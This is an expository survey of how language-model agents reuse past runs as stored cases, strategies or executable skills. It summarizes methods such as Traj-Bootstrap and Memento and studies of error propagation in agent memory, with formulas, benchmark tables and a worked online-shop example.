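# Replay, strategy extraction and skill synthesis: three ways language-model agents learn from past runs

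## What an agent can keep from past runs: cases, strategies and skills

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task by taking actions, such as opening a web page, running a command or calling another program. The model reads each result and chooses what to do next. Developers use such agents to write software, operate websites and search for information. By default, an agent starts each task with no record of earlier ones. To change this without retraining the model, researchers have tried saving information from past runs and giving it to the agent in later ones. Some systems save a record of a whole run, called a case. Others save a strategy, which is general advice in words, or an executable skill, which is a program that the agent has written and can call again.

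### How an agent works, and why it forgets

The agent works in a loop. At each step it receives an observation, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command. The software around the model, called the harness, adds this observation to the context, which is all the text the model receives as input, including the instructions, the task and the steps so far. The model then writes an action, often after some reasoning. The harness carries out the action, the environment returns a new observation, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or runs out of steps. *EchoPath* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, credits an earlier system, ReAct, with establishing this alternation of reasoning and acting. More formally, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as a policy, a rule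 that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the history so far.

The record of one run is a trajectory. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, define it as the sequence

τ = ((o₁, a₁), …, (o_T, a_T)),

where o is an observation, a is the action that follows it, and T is the number of steps. Many systems also keep the reasoning between the two.

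The loop doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Whatever the model works out during a run exists only in its context, and the next task starts with a new context. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and treats the next one as if it were new.

Agents tend to repeat their mistakes. For *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues read hundreds of trajectories from IBM's agent and a standard research agent. Few of the failures came from missing knowledge. The model knew how to use an API (a set of commands that lets one program use another) but read only part of the output, or it knew that the user had contacts but picked the wrong one. These are procedural mistakes, so the record of an agent's earlier runs ought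 to contain what it needs to avoid repeating them.

An agent can learn from past runs by updating its weights or by changing its instructions, tools or stored memory. *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) calls the first kind of method training-based and the second training-free. Methods that keep cases, strategies or executable skills are all training-free. According to *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), widely deployed agents keep experience in external stores of this sort by default. The paper criticizes this practice because a stored note changes what the model reads but not the model itself, so the new ability depends on the note being there.

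### Finding stored text and putting it in context

If the store is small, the harness can paste all of it into the context. Thousands of trajectories will not fit, so the system has to choose, and it usually chooses by similarity to the new task. A separate neural network, an embedding model, turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its training has arranged these vectors so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The system then compares two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

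cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of the usual hundreds. A new task about refunded orders has the vector (3, 4), a stored run about cancelled orders has (4, 3), and a stored run about changing the price of a jacket has (4, −3). All three have length 5. The new task scores 24/25 = 0.96 against the cancelled orders and 0 against the jacket, so the system retrieves the run about cancelled orders. In general, it retrieves the k highest-scoring items, where k is often small, and puts their text in the context.

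Luo and colleagues write the whole arrangement as

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t), with m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t).

Here I stands for the fixed instructions, M for the store, and m_t for what the system retrieves from M at step t. The weights θ also stay fixed, so all the learning happens in M.

A high cosine means that two tasks resemble each other, but one may still not be useful for the other. Jayaram and colleagues found almost the same average cosine for tasks that improved with retrieved advice (0.463) and tasks that got worse (0.468). Retrieved text also costs money because the harness sends it again at every step. In the same study, a set of 191 pieces of advice raised the number of tokens per task (the units of text a model's operator pays for) by 78 percent.

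A model does not have to follow what it retrieves. In the medical agent of *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026), the harness inserts the retrieved items into the prompt at every step of a task, but the agent decides whether the conditions for using them hold and can ignore or override them. This helps protect the agent from bad advice, but it is also one reason good advice sometimes has no effect.

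### Three levels of stored experience

The division into cases, strategies and skills comes from *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts what agents learn from experience by how abstract the stored item is. Later work such as *Co-Evolving Skill Generation and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same three groups.

| Level | What the store holds | Operation that produces it | How the agent uses it | How someone can check it |
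|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A trajectory or solution, almost unchanged | Copying | Reads it as an example | Look up whether that run succeeded |
| Strategy | A rule or list of steps in words | Summarizing one run or comparing several | Reads it as advice | Run tasks with and without it |
| Executable skill | A function with inputs and preconditions | Writing code | Calls it as a single action | Run it on inputs with a known answer |

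A case-level store is a set of trajectories, {τ₁, …, τ_N}. Hu and colleagues also count bare solutions as cases, such as working code without the steps that led to it. The advantage of a case is that it keeps the situation together with the action that worked in it. However, a case takes up a lot of context, and much of what it contains may be irrelevant to the next task.

A strategy leaves most of this out. Luo and colleagues describe the operation as one that takes a batch of similar trajectories and returns a set of rules K, with the condition

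|K| ≪ Σ |τ|,

meaning that the rules must be much shorter than the runs they came from put together. In practice the reduction can go through several stages. From 147 trajectories of the model DeepSeek-V3.2, the IBM pipeline extracted 290 short lessons and then merged near-duplicates into 191 rules, 144 of which rested on a single lesson. Hu and colleagues distinguish single insights from workflows, which are ordered lists of steps, and from patterns, which are templates for reasoning about a kind of problem. All of these guide the model's planning. None of them does anything in the environment until the model turns it into actions.

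Hu and colleagues set three requirements for an executable skill: the agent must be able to call it, its outcome must be verifiable, and it must combine with other skills into longer routines. Jiang and colleagues define a skill more formally as S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition for when the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the condition for when it has finished, and R is the interface, which specifies the skill's name, inputs and outputs. This definition doesn't include a test, though for code a test is the obvious way to meet Hu and colleagues' verification requirement. Jiang and colleagues also let π consist of plain-language instructions, which Hu and colleagues would classify as a strategy. The word "skill" is therefore ambiguous in this literature. A skill package, which is a folder with a SKILL.md file of instructions and sometimes scripts, can be either a strategy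 or an executable skill in Hu and colleagues' terms.

### One task at all three levels

An invented example shows the differences. On 5 March, an agent working in the admin site of an online shop has to count last month's cancelled orders. The right answer is 47, the number of orders placed in February that now have the status "Cancelled".

In one run the agent opens the list of orders, filters it by status and date, counts 20 rows and answers 20. It has overlooked a line under the table with the words "page 1 of 3". In another run it begins the same way, notices the line and carries on:

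| Step | Observation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dashboard with a menu | Open "Sales", then "Orders" |
| 2 | All orders, 20 rows to a page | Set status to "Cancelled" and dates to 1–28 February |
| 3 | 20 rows, page 1 of 3 | Open page 2 |
| 4 | 20 rows, page 2 of 3 | Open page 3 |
| 5 | 7 rows, page 3 of 3 | Answer 47 |

The case is this table, nearly unchanged, plus the task and a note that the answer was right. When someone asks in April for March's cancelled orders, the agent can follow the case almost line by line. The case would also help with counting pending or refunded orders, because the menu path and the filters are the same. It would help less with counting product reviews, because the agent would have to work out for itself that the page-turning still applies but the menu path does not.

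For drawing a strategy the failed run is valuable too, because the two runs part ways at a single point, step 3. A comparison of them might yield this rule:

> When a question asks how many records match, set the filters first, then go through every page of the table before counting.

The rule does not include a specific menu, status or month, so it also applies to reviews, customers and invoices, and to other companies' sites. It does not help the agent find the list of orders. The agent must still go through the pages itself and could make a mistake each time.

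The skill turns the successful procedure into code:

```python
def count_orders(status, start, end):
    """Count orders placed from start to end that have this status.
    Needs: a logged-in session; a site that returns an empty
    table for any page after the last one."""
    total, page = 0, 1
    while True:
        rows = read_order_table(status, start, end, page)
        if not rows:
            return total
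        total += len(rows)
        page += 1

# Test
assert count_orders("Cancelled", "2026-02-01", "2026-02-28") == 47
```

The helper `read_order_table` opens one page of the filtered list and returns its rows. With this function, the agent can find the month with the most cancelled orders last year in twelve calls, instead of filtering and paging through the list for each month. The function doesn't help with reviews, and a redesign of the site could break it. It also hides the choice to select orders by the date customers placed them, so even though the code passes its test, a manager who wants to know how many cancellations the shop processed in February will get the wrong number.

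A rule much like the one in the example caused a real failure at IBM. Jayaram and colleagues found that their system had drawn the same advice on reading long lists from many separate runs: "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned". The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the API returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent took the first page for the last and stopped. It failed a task that it had passed without stored advice. The researchers rewrote the rule by hand so that the agent sets the page size itself and continues until it gets an empty page. Completion of the hardest group of tasks rose from 66.7 to 73.0 percent. The number of runs that had produced the rule did not show whether it was correct, and a rule in words is not tested before the agent relies on it. A function with the same mistake would have failed the first time it was tested on a list of known length with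 more than one page.

### Case-based reasoning and the appeal of the concrete

Storing cases is much older than language models. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace the approach to Roger Schank's work on how people are reminded of earlier situations, and to CYRUS, a program Janet Kolodner built at Yale in the early 1980s. CYRUS answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza describe four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it fails, and retain whatever looks useful for later. A doctor reasons this way when they recall a patient they saw two weeks ago with the same symptoms and start from that diagnosis.

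Replay in a language-model agent follows the same cycle. *Memento* (2025) describes it as a probability model in which the agent picks a case from memory, the language model produces an action from the current state and that case, the environment returns a reward, and the agent adds the new state, action and reward to its memory. The language model now reuses and revises the old solution, whereas some earlier systems relied on an explicit model of the subject to do this.

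Aamodt and Plaza argued for keeping cases on practical grounds, since it is usually easier to keep a concrete experience than to generalize from it. They describe PROTOS, a system designed on the view that a program should generalize from cases very cautiously, if at all. CYRUS instead built general episodes from what its cases had in common. The disagreement continues, with language models now doing the generalizing.

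### More abstract does not mean better

Luo and colleagues also grade experience by abstraction, but on a different scale. Natural-language rules are at the shallow end, "modular skeletons" (in effect, workflows without the surrounding prose) are in the middle, and changes to the model's weights from training on trajectories are at the deep end. (Their survey also describes memory developing from storage through reflection to experience, but that sequence concerns how much the runs have been processed.) The highest level is therefore code for Hu and colleagues and weights for Luo and colleagues. This matters because a person can read, test and delete a function, but can't do any of these with a change spread over billions of numbers.

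Both scales measure distance from the original run, and an item's higher position on either is no reason to expect an agent to do better with it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their survey does not comprehensively compare performance. No single benchmark covers all the stages, and the original studies' results are hard to compare because they used different models, environments and prompts. Hu and colleagues expect robust agents to combine levels, using strategies to plan and skills to carry out the plan.

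The limited evidence within a single level is mixed. Jayaram and colleagues at first asked a model to condense its lessons into a short list, and it produced twelve rules that read well. On the AppWorld benchmark, those twelve raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion by 2.9 percentage points, while the full set of 191 raised it by 9.5. The researchers think most of the difference came from lessons that had come up only once, which a summarizer drops as unimportant. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with fewer rules than with its full set. It completed 39.9 percent of tasks with no stored advice, 51.2 percent with all 199 of its rules and 55.4 percent with about 29 that the system selected for each task. These results suggest that a shorter, tidier collection isn't always better, but the experiments compare only collections of strategies, so they can't settle whether a strategy works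 better than a case or a function.

### Deciding what to generalize

A person or a system has to decide how far to generalize from each experience. Psychologists call this kind of control metacognition, or thinking about thinking. Liu and van der Schaar describe it as a two-layer process in which the upper layer monitors, evaluates and regulates the reasoning or learning in the lower one. For an agent with a store of past runs, this means judging which runs belong together, how widely a lesson applies, and what to leave in its original form. In the shop example, the agent would have to recognize that the failed and successful runs make a pair, then decide whether the lesson applies only to this list of orders or to any table with pages. Strategies depend most on these judgments, because a rule that is too broad or too narrow no longer contains the details that would reveal the error.

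Liu and van der Schaar call metacognition intrinsic when the agent makes such decisions itself and extrinsic when its designers have fixed them in advance. They judge most current systems to be largely extrinsic. IBM's pipeline combines the two. Its designers decided that each run should yield one to three lessons, and that two lessons should merge only if following one amounts to following the other. The model writes the lessons and decides whether two of them meet that condition.

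### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on learning from past runs comes from a small number of benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with automatic scoring.

- ALFWorld is a simulated home in text form, where the agent does chores such as heating a potato and putting it on a table.
- ScienceWorld, also in text, has the agent carry out experiments from elementary-school science, for instance to find out whether an object conducts electricity.
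- WebShop is a mock online store with more than a million products, in which the agent must find and buy an item that fits a description.
- WebArena consists of working copies of several kinds of website, among them a forum, a code-hosting service, and a shop with an admin site like the one in the example above.
- AppWorld simulates nine everyday applications, including email, payments and music, which the agent operates by writing Python code against 457 APIs.
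- Terminal-Bench sets tasks at a computer's command line, such as building a program or configuring a server, and runs tests on the result.

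## Replaying successful runs as examples: Traj-Bootstrap

In Traj-Bootstrap, an agent attempts many tasks, keeps records of the runs that succeeded, and reads the most relevant ones as examples when it works on later tasks. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) proposed it in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* as an alternative to adapting an agent by hand. To make an agent do well at one kind of task, developers usually write special prompts, pick good examples, or redesign the actions the agent can take. Traj-Bootstrap changes only the examples in the prompts, and the agent produces those itself.

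### How the agent uses its past runs

The agent alternates between reasoning and acting, as in ReAct, but it writes a plan first. The harness searches the database of past runs before the model plans, and again at every later decision:

1. The harness retrieves runs with a similar goal, and the model writes a plan.
2. The environment returns its first observation, and the harness retrieves examples by goal, plan and observation.
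3. The model reasons about the latest observation.
4. The harness retrieves examples by goal, plan and this new reasoning.
5. The model chooses an action, and the environment returns the next observation.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the task ends or the agent runs out of steps.

When a search uses several keys, the harness compares each key with the matching part of a stored run and averages the similarity scores. Suppose an agent in ALFWorld's simulated home has to heat a potato and put it on a table. It is holding the potato and has just reasoned that it needs the microwave. One stored run, about cooling a potato, scores 0.9 for its goal, 0.7 for its plan and 0.2 for its reasoning, an average of 0.6. Another, about heating an egg, scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, an average of 0.8. A search by goal alone would have returned the potato run, but the egg run is more useful at this step. The harness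 shows the model only the relevant segment of each run. It always retrieves the same number of examples, so the prompt doesn't grow with the database.

### Why the database holds only successes

When a run ends, the environment reports success or failure. Traj-Bootstrap adds successful runs to the database and discards the rest, because a single result at the end of a long run does not show which actions caused it. This is known as the credit assignment problem. The failed run in the online shop, for instance, was correct until the agent overlooked the second page. If the harness gave the model that run as an example, nothing would distinguish the good steps from the mistake. Comparing the run with a successful one could locate the mistake, but this would produce a strategy rather than a case.

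Successes have a milder form of the same problem. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful trajectories led to failures when the agent later retrieved them, because the original run had reached its goal despite bad decisions. Storing only successful runs also biases the database toward tasks the agent can already do, since a task it always fails never contributes an example, even if one would be useful.

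### Choosing between whole databases

Identical trials of Traj-Bootstrap end with different accuracies. A run that enters the database early can steer many later runs toward the same way of solving a task, and those runs then enter the database too. Sarukkai and colleagues use this variation in database-level curation, which starts several databases in parallel. The agent attempts each training task once with every database and adds each successful run to the database it was using. After 10 tasks, and each time that number doubles, the system ranks the databases by their success on recent tasks and replaces the worst with a copy of the best. The copy and the original then grow separately.

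The idea comes from population-based training, in which several neural networks train side by side and copies of the stronger ones replace the weaker ones. Sarukkai and colleagues select whole databases because a collection's value depends partly on how well its examples complement each other. Twenty excellent records of heating food would be less useful than a mixture that also covers cleaning and cooling.

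Running several databases multiplies the number of training runs. The earliest selections are also partly luck. If an agent's true success rate is 73 percent, its measured rate over ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so two equally good databases could easily have very different measured rates at the first comparison.

### Scoring individual runs

Deleting a weak database also deletes any good runs in it. The other procedure, exemplar-level curation, therefore gives each trajectory τ a score of its own:

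Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ).

Both sums run over the tasks for which the agent retrieved τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is the number of times the agent retrieved τ during that task. Suppose it retrieved a trajectory five times in a task that succeeded, three times in a task that failed, and twice in another task that succeeded. The score is

Q = (1 × 5 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7.

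Two of the three tasks succeeded, so an unweighted average would be 0.67. The weights make a task count more when the trajectory informed more of its decisions. For every training task, the system then collects the successful runs from all the databases and keeps only the one with the highest Q.

Q measures how often the agent succeeds when it retrieves a trajectory, which is not quite the same as how much the trajectory helps. A run that the agent retrieves only for easy tasks will score well even if it contributes nothing, while one that raises the success rate on a group of hard tasks from 20 to 60 percent will score only about 0.6. The selection rule reduces this problem because it compares runs that solved the same training task, and the agent is likely to retrieve those runs for similar later tasks.

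### Results

Sarukkai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used ALFWorld, InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database, and Wordcraft, a game of combining elements to make a target item. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Before | Traj-Bootstrap | With both kinds of curation |
|---|---|---|---|
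| ALFWorld | 73 | 89 | 93 |
| Wordcraft | 55 | 64 | 68 |
| InterCode-SQL | 75 | 79 | 82 |

(The poster that Sarukkai and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference, which supplies the last two curation figures, has 74 and 78 for InterCode-SQL instead of 75 and 79.)

Simply collecting successful runs removed 59 percent of the failures on ALFWorld but only 20 percent on Wordcraft and 16 percent on InterCode-SQL. ALFWorld builds its tasks from a few templates, so the database nearly always contains a task similar to the new one. This probably explains part of the difference. Accuracy rose as the agent attempted more tasks and the database grew. Curation then added about four points on each benchmark, so the quality of the stored runs matters as well as their number.

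The poster also compares replay with other ways to improve the agent. The full system gained 20 points, which matches its rise on ALFWorld from 73 to 93 percent. Upgrading the model from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o gained 15, and engineering the agent for the specific task gained 18. Allowing four attempts at each task and counting it as solved if any succeeded gained 21. Repeated attempts did slightly better than replay, but the operator pays for up to four runs of every new task and needs some way to tell which worked. With replay, most of that expense falls in the training phase. Sarukkai and colleagues estimate that using their method with the smaller model instead of upgrading to GPT-4o would save more than $500,000 over a million tasks.

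The stored runs can also serve as training data. GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the curated collection was about as accurate as the agent that read the runs as examples.

### Synapse: complete trajectories as examples

Language-model agents used whole trajectories as examples before Traj-Bootstrap. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an agent that operated web pages, at a time when the code of one page could fill a model's context. Other agents saved space by using short plans or multiple-choice questions as examples. *Synapse* instead shortened the observations so that complete runs would fit.

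On Mind2Web, a set of recorded human tasks on real websites, the leading earlier method showed the model the 50 page elements most likely to matter. Synapse showed five for the current page and three for each earlier one. The shorter lists included the element the agent needed only 53 percent of the time, down from 86 percent, but they improved accuracy. For new tasks on familiar websites, GPT-3.5 got 17.4 percent of steps right with the earlier method and 25.2 percent with the shorter lists. Adding complete trajectories as fixed examples raised this to 29.2 percent, and retrieving the most similar trajectories instead raised it to 30.6 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the shorter observations and the format of the examples, and little came from retrieval. The agent still completed only 2.4 percent of whole tasks.

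Traj-Bootstrap collects its own examples, whereas Synapse's examples on Mind2Web came from people. Traj-Bootstrap also searches its memory at each decision, rather than once at the start of a task as Synapse does, so it can use different runs for different parts of the same task.

### Memento: learning which case to retrieve

The research agent *Memento* stores much less of each run. Its planner, GPT-4.1, breaks a question into subtasks, and another model carries them out with search engines and other tools. Each stored case consists of the task, the plan and a label for success or failure. *Memento* keeps failed cases so that the planner can avoid their plans, but the planner has to work out what was wrong with them.

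One version of *Memento* retrieves cases by similarity. Another trains a small neural network, Q(s, c), to estimate the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if the planner sees case c. The result r of each run is 1 or 0, and training reduces the loss

L = −r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c)).

If the network predicts 0.8, the loss is about 0.22 when the run succeeds and about 1.61 when it fails, so training changes the network more after a failure. The system retrieves the cases with the highest predicted values. Traj-Bootstrap's Q gives a trajectory one score for all tasks, but this network's prediction depends on the current task, so the same case can rank high for one task and low for another.

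*Memento*'s tests on DeepResearcher, a collection of question-answering datasets, show that a few cases are enough. As scored by a grading model, the agent answered 72.2 percent of questions correctly with no cases, 77.9 percent with one, 78.5 percent with four and 78.1 percent with 32. Cases from four of the datasets also raised scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points on three others with different styles of question.

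The results are less favorable in a test over five rounds of learning. Accuracy rose from 80.5 to 85.4 percent with learned retrieval, but it also rose from 78.7 to 84.5 percent without case memory. The cases added 1.8 points in the first round and 1.0 in the last, so most of the improvement over the rounds can't have come from them. Learned retrieval beat plain similarity by 0.6 to 1.0 points in every round, a small gain for training an extra network.

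### Contextual Experience Replay: summaries under another name

Liu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents*, argue that long, raw records of observations and actions are hard to use in complex environments. In their system, a model reads each trajectory and writes two kinds of note. One kind describes useful pages, with their addresses and likely uses. The other gives step-by-step procedures, with placeholders for specific names, such as "navigate to forum {forum name}". Before a new task, the model selects up to five notes of each kind. This isn't replay in the sense used here, because the notes contain strategies and facts about a website rather than cases.

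On WebArena, the agent (GPT-4o) solved 24.3 percent of tasks without notes. It solved 33.2 percent when it learned only from its own earlier attempts, with 11 percent more input tokens, and 36.7 percent when it also had notes from human demonstrations, with 17 percent more. It was not told which of its attempts had succeeded. Summaries thus avoid two drawbacks of replay, long prompts and the need to check every run.

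However, in tests on ALFWorld with the model Qwen 2.5-7B, *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that elaborate memory systems improved little on simple retrieval of past runs, and sometimes did worse. ALFWorld suits replay because its runs are short and its tasks are similar.

### Knowing which runs succeeded

Traj-Bootstrap depends on a verifier, a program or person that decides whether a run reached its goal. In a benchmark, the environment does this automatically. Sarukkai and Zhang's *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents* describes another setting, in which an agent writes low-level code for machine-learning operations and the system stores a solution only if it compiles and passes its tests. Many everyday tasks, such as writing a report or planning a trip, have no comparable test.

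Contextual Experience Replay provides some evidence that a verifier helps. Its system solved 33.5 percent of tasks when it learned only from runs that WebArena's own checker had marked as successful, compared with 31.4 percent when it learned from all runs. The difference is modest, but the system rewrites each run before storing it, whereas an agent using raw replay would read the failed actions themselves.

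A verifier can't detect whether the collection as a whole is becoming too uniform. Sarukkai and Zhang list this among the open questions, since an agent that keeps retrieving one successful approach may never try a better one.

### Similar tasks, different details

Replay helps less as new tasks become less similar to the stored ones. Zheng and colleagues measured this on Mind2Web, using the distance between the vectors of a new task and its retrieved examples as the measure of dissimilarity.

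| New tasks | Average distance | Gain from retrieval, GPT-3.5 | Gain from retrieval, CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On familiar websites | 17.0 | +1.4 points | +1.9 points |
| On new websites in familiar fields | 24.3 | +1.5 points | +1.0 points |
| In new fields | 32.9 | +0.2 points | −0.2 points |

Even a closely related run can mislead an agent, because it contains old names, dates and file paths. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Retrieval* with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They collected 623 successful runs from WebArena, AppWorld and WorkArena, a benchmark of office work in business software. From these they made 2,391 new tasks that kept the procedure but changed details such as the user, file or date. For each new task, the system selected one past run and gave the agent either the full trajectory or a short note that the model had written from it for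 that task. The note described the steps that still applied, the values to look up again, the conditions for using the old procedure, and a final check. In the shop example, a note for the April request would explain how to filter and page through the orders but leave out February's dates.

The agent solved 51.6 percent of tasks with the full trajectory and 62.3 percent with the note. It also used 48.9 percent fewer tokens with the note, even counting those spent writing it. Both versions started from the same run, and the system had found a reusable one for 94.8 percent of tasks, so poor retrieval does not explain the gap. The full trajectory was less useful when the run was long or more of the details had changed. The prompt told the agent to treat the history as advice and not to repeat it literally, but this warning alone did not solve the problem. These results are strong evidence against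 showing a current model the full trajectory on long tasks with changing details.

### Room in the context

*LifelongAgentBench* (2025) measured how an agent's success rate changes as it reads more past runs. The agent read its most recent successful runs, without searching for similar ones. Its tasks involved querying a database, running operating-system commands, or searching a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). The table shows the percentage of tasks that the model Llama-3.1-8B solved.

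| Past runs in the context | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 19 | 41 | 73 | 75 | 78 |
| Operating system | 43 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| Knowledge graph | 28 | 35 | 33 | out of memory | out of memory |

Database runs are short, and the agent kept improving with up to 64 of them as examples, although most of the gain came from the first four. In a separate experiment, replaying 16 of the longer knowledge-graph runs raised the average input from about 3,000 to 56,000 tokens, but success rose only from 27 to 32 percent. These figures are noisy. With 16 database runs as examples, the same model scored 75 percent in one experiment and 61 percent in another.

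The effect also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-32B solved 82 percent of the database tasks with no past runs and between 71 and 77 percent with them. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 81 percent with no past runs to 90 percent with 64. A high score without past runs therefore doesn't by itself determine whether an agent will benefit from them.

*LifelongAgentBench* also tried a way to use many runs without putting them all in one prompt. The system divides the runs into groups, asks the model for an answer with each group, and takes a vote. With 16 knowledge-graph runs in 16 groups, the average input fell to about 11,000 tokens and success was 34 percent. On the database tasks, the same division raised success from 61 to 75 percent. *LIMBO* (2026) instead proposes a system that decides how to use replay for each task by weighing the likely benefit against the extra computation.

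## Agents that copy their own mistakes

An agent that learns by replay can copy its own mistakes if it has stored them. Traj-Bootstrap limits this risk by storing only runs that the environment has marked as successful, but many agents have no such check. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how different rules for adding and deleting stored cases affect three agents over long series of tasks.

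### Three agents and four rules for adding cases

EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records by writing code that queries them. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds. CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of traffic between connected devices and identifies the type of attack. All three agents use GPT-4o-mini in most of the experiments.

| Agent | Test tasks | Cases at the start | Cases retrieved per task | What counts as success |
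|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 2,392 | 100 | 4 | The correct answer |
| AgentDriver | 2,000 | 180 | 1 | A path close to the reference path (average error below 2.5) |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 1,200 | 100 | 3 | The correct attack type |

After each task, one of four rules decides whether the new run enters the store:

- Fixed memory adds nothing, so the agent keeps only its initial cases.
- Add-all stores every run.
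- Automatic selection stores a run if a language model judges it to be good. For EHRAgent, this judgment is simply the agent's own signal that it considers the task finished.
- Strict selection stores a run only if its output matches the true answer or, for driving, comes close enough to the reference path.

Xiong and colleagues call the strict rule "human evaluation", but they simulated the human by looking up the true answers. An agent in ordinary use doesn't have those answers, so the strict results show how well an agent could do with a nearly perfect judge. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved under each rule.

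| Rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add-all | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Automatic selection | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict selection | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

On the health-record and driving tasks, storing every new case led to worse results than storing none. The number of cases does not explain the differences between selection methods. AgentDriver solved 14 percentage points more tasks with strict selection than with automatic selection, although the two methods stored almost the same number of cases (1,178 and 1,161).

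The rules made almost no difference to intrusion detection in these 2025 results, but they mattered in the version published at the ACL conference in 2026. In the newer results, as reproduced in a set of Japanese slides (Ida, 2026, *最先端NLP勉強会2026*), CIC-IoT Agent solved 71.5 percent of tasks with fixed memory, 59.9 percent with add-all and 85.4 percent with strict selection. The figures for the other two agents barely changed between versions. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that some agents are unaffected by bad cases.

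### Experience-following

For each task, Xiong and colleagues compared the new input with the retrieved inputs, and the new output with the retrieved outputs. The measures depend on the agent. For EHRAgent, input similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of two questions, and output similarity comes from a program that detects plagiarism in code. For AgentDriver, the similarity of two paths v₁ and v₂ is

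exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²),

which is 1 for identical paths, 0.37 for paths at a distance of 1, and 0.02 at a distance of 2. For CIC-IoT Agent, input similarity depends on the average relative difference between the traffic measurements, and output similarity on the embeddings of the answers.

As the stores grew, the agents found closer matches for new tasks, and the closer the match, the more their outputs resembled the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this relationship the experience-following property. AgentDriver showed the same pattern with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

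Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so this correlation alone does not prove that the agents were copying. A further experiment with AgentDriver provides stronger evidence. The researchers retrieved the same cases but replaced the agent's own path in each one with the reference path. Under every rule that added cases, the agent initially did better with the corrected versions. In another test, they added random noise to the paths in the initial store and added no new cases, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. The content of the retrieved cases therefore affected the outputs.

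### How one mistake spreads

Experience-following helps when the stored output is right. When it is wrong, the agent may copy the error and then store the copy, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. The online shop from the earlier example shows how this could happen under add-all:

1. The agent counts February's cancelled orders, overlooks the second and third pages, and answers 20 instead of 47. The harness stores the run.
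2. A manager asks for February's refunded orders. The harness retrieves the first run as the closest match. The agent follows it, counts only the first page, and again answers 20. The harness stores this run too.
3. The manager asks for March's cancelled orders. The harness retrieves both runs, and they agree on the procedure. The agent has no sign that anything is wrong, and it produces a third bad case.
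4. If the agent later gets a count right, that run has to compete with three wrong ones for the few places in the prompt.

Each step makes a wrong example more likely to appear in the next prompt. In AgentDriver, the gap between ordinary and corrected cases kept widening under add-all and automatic selection.

The gap narrowed under strict selection, and after roughly 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the reference paths. Ida suggests this is because the reference path is what a human driver did, which may not be the best path. Xiong and colleagues added a synthetic task with exact answers for the 2026 version, and in that task the agent never did better with its own outputs than with the correct ones.

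### How accurate the judge must be

The synthetic task also shows how much error a store can tolerate. The agent receives a list of numbers and predicts the value of a hidden linear function, with six past predictions as examples. A prediction succeeds if it is within 1.0 of the true value. The researchers varied only the maximum error allowed for a prediction to enter the store.

| Largest error allowed into the store | Tasks solved (%) |
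|---|---|
| Nothing added | 67.53 |
| 1.0 | 70.95 |
| 1.2 | 67.35 |
| 1.4 | 65.78 |
| 1.6 | 63.18 |
| No limit | 55.48 |

The agent lost the benefit of learning even when the predictions it stored had errors only slightly too large. A judge that catches only large errors would therefore leave this agent worse off than if it stored nothing.

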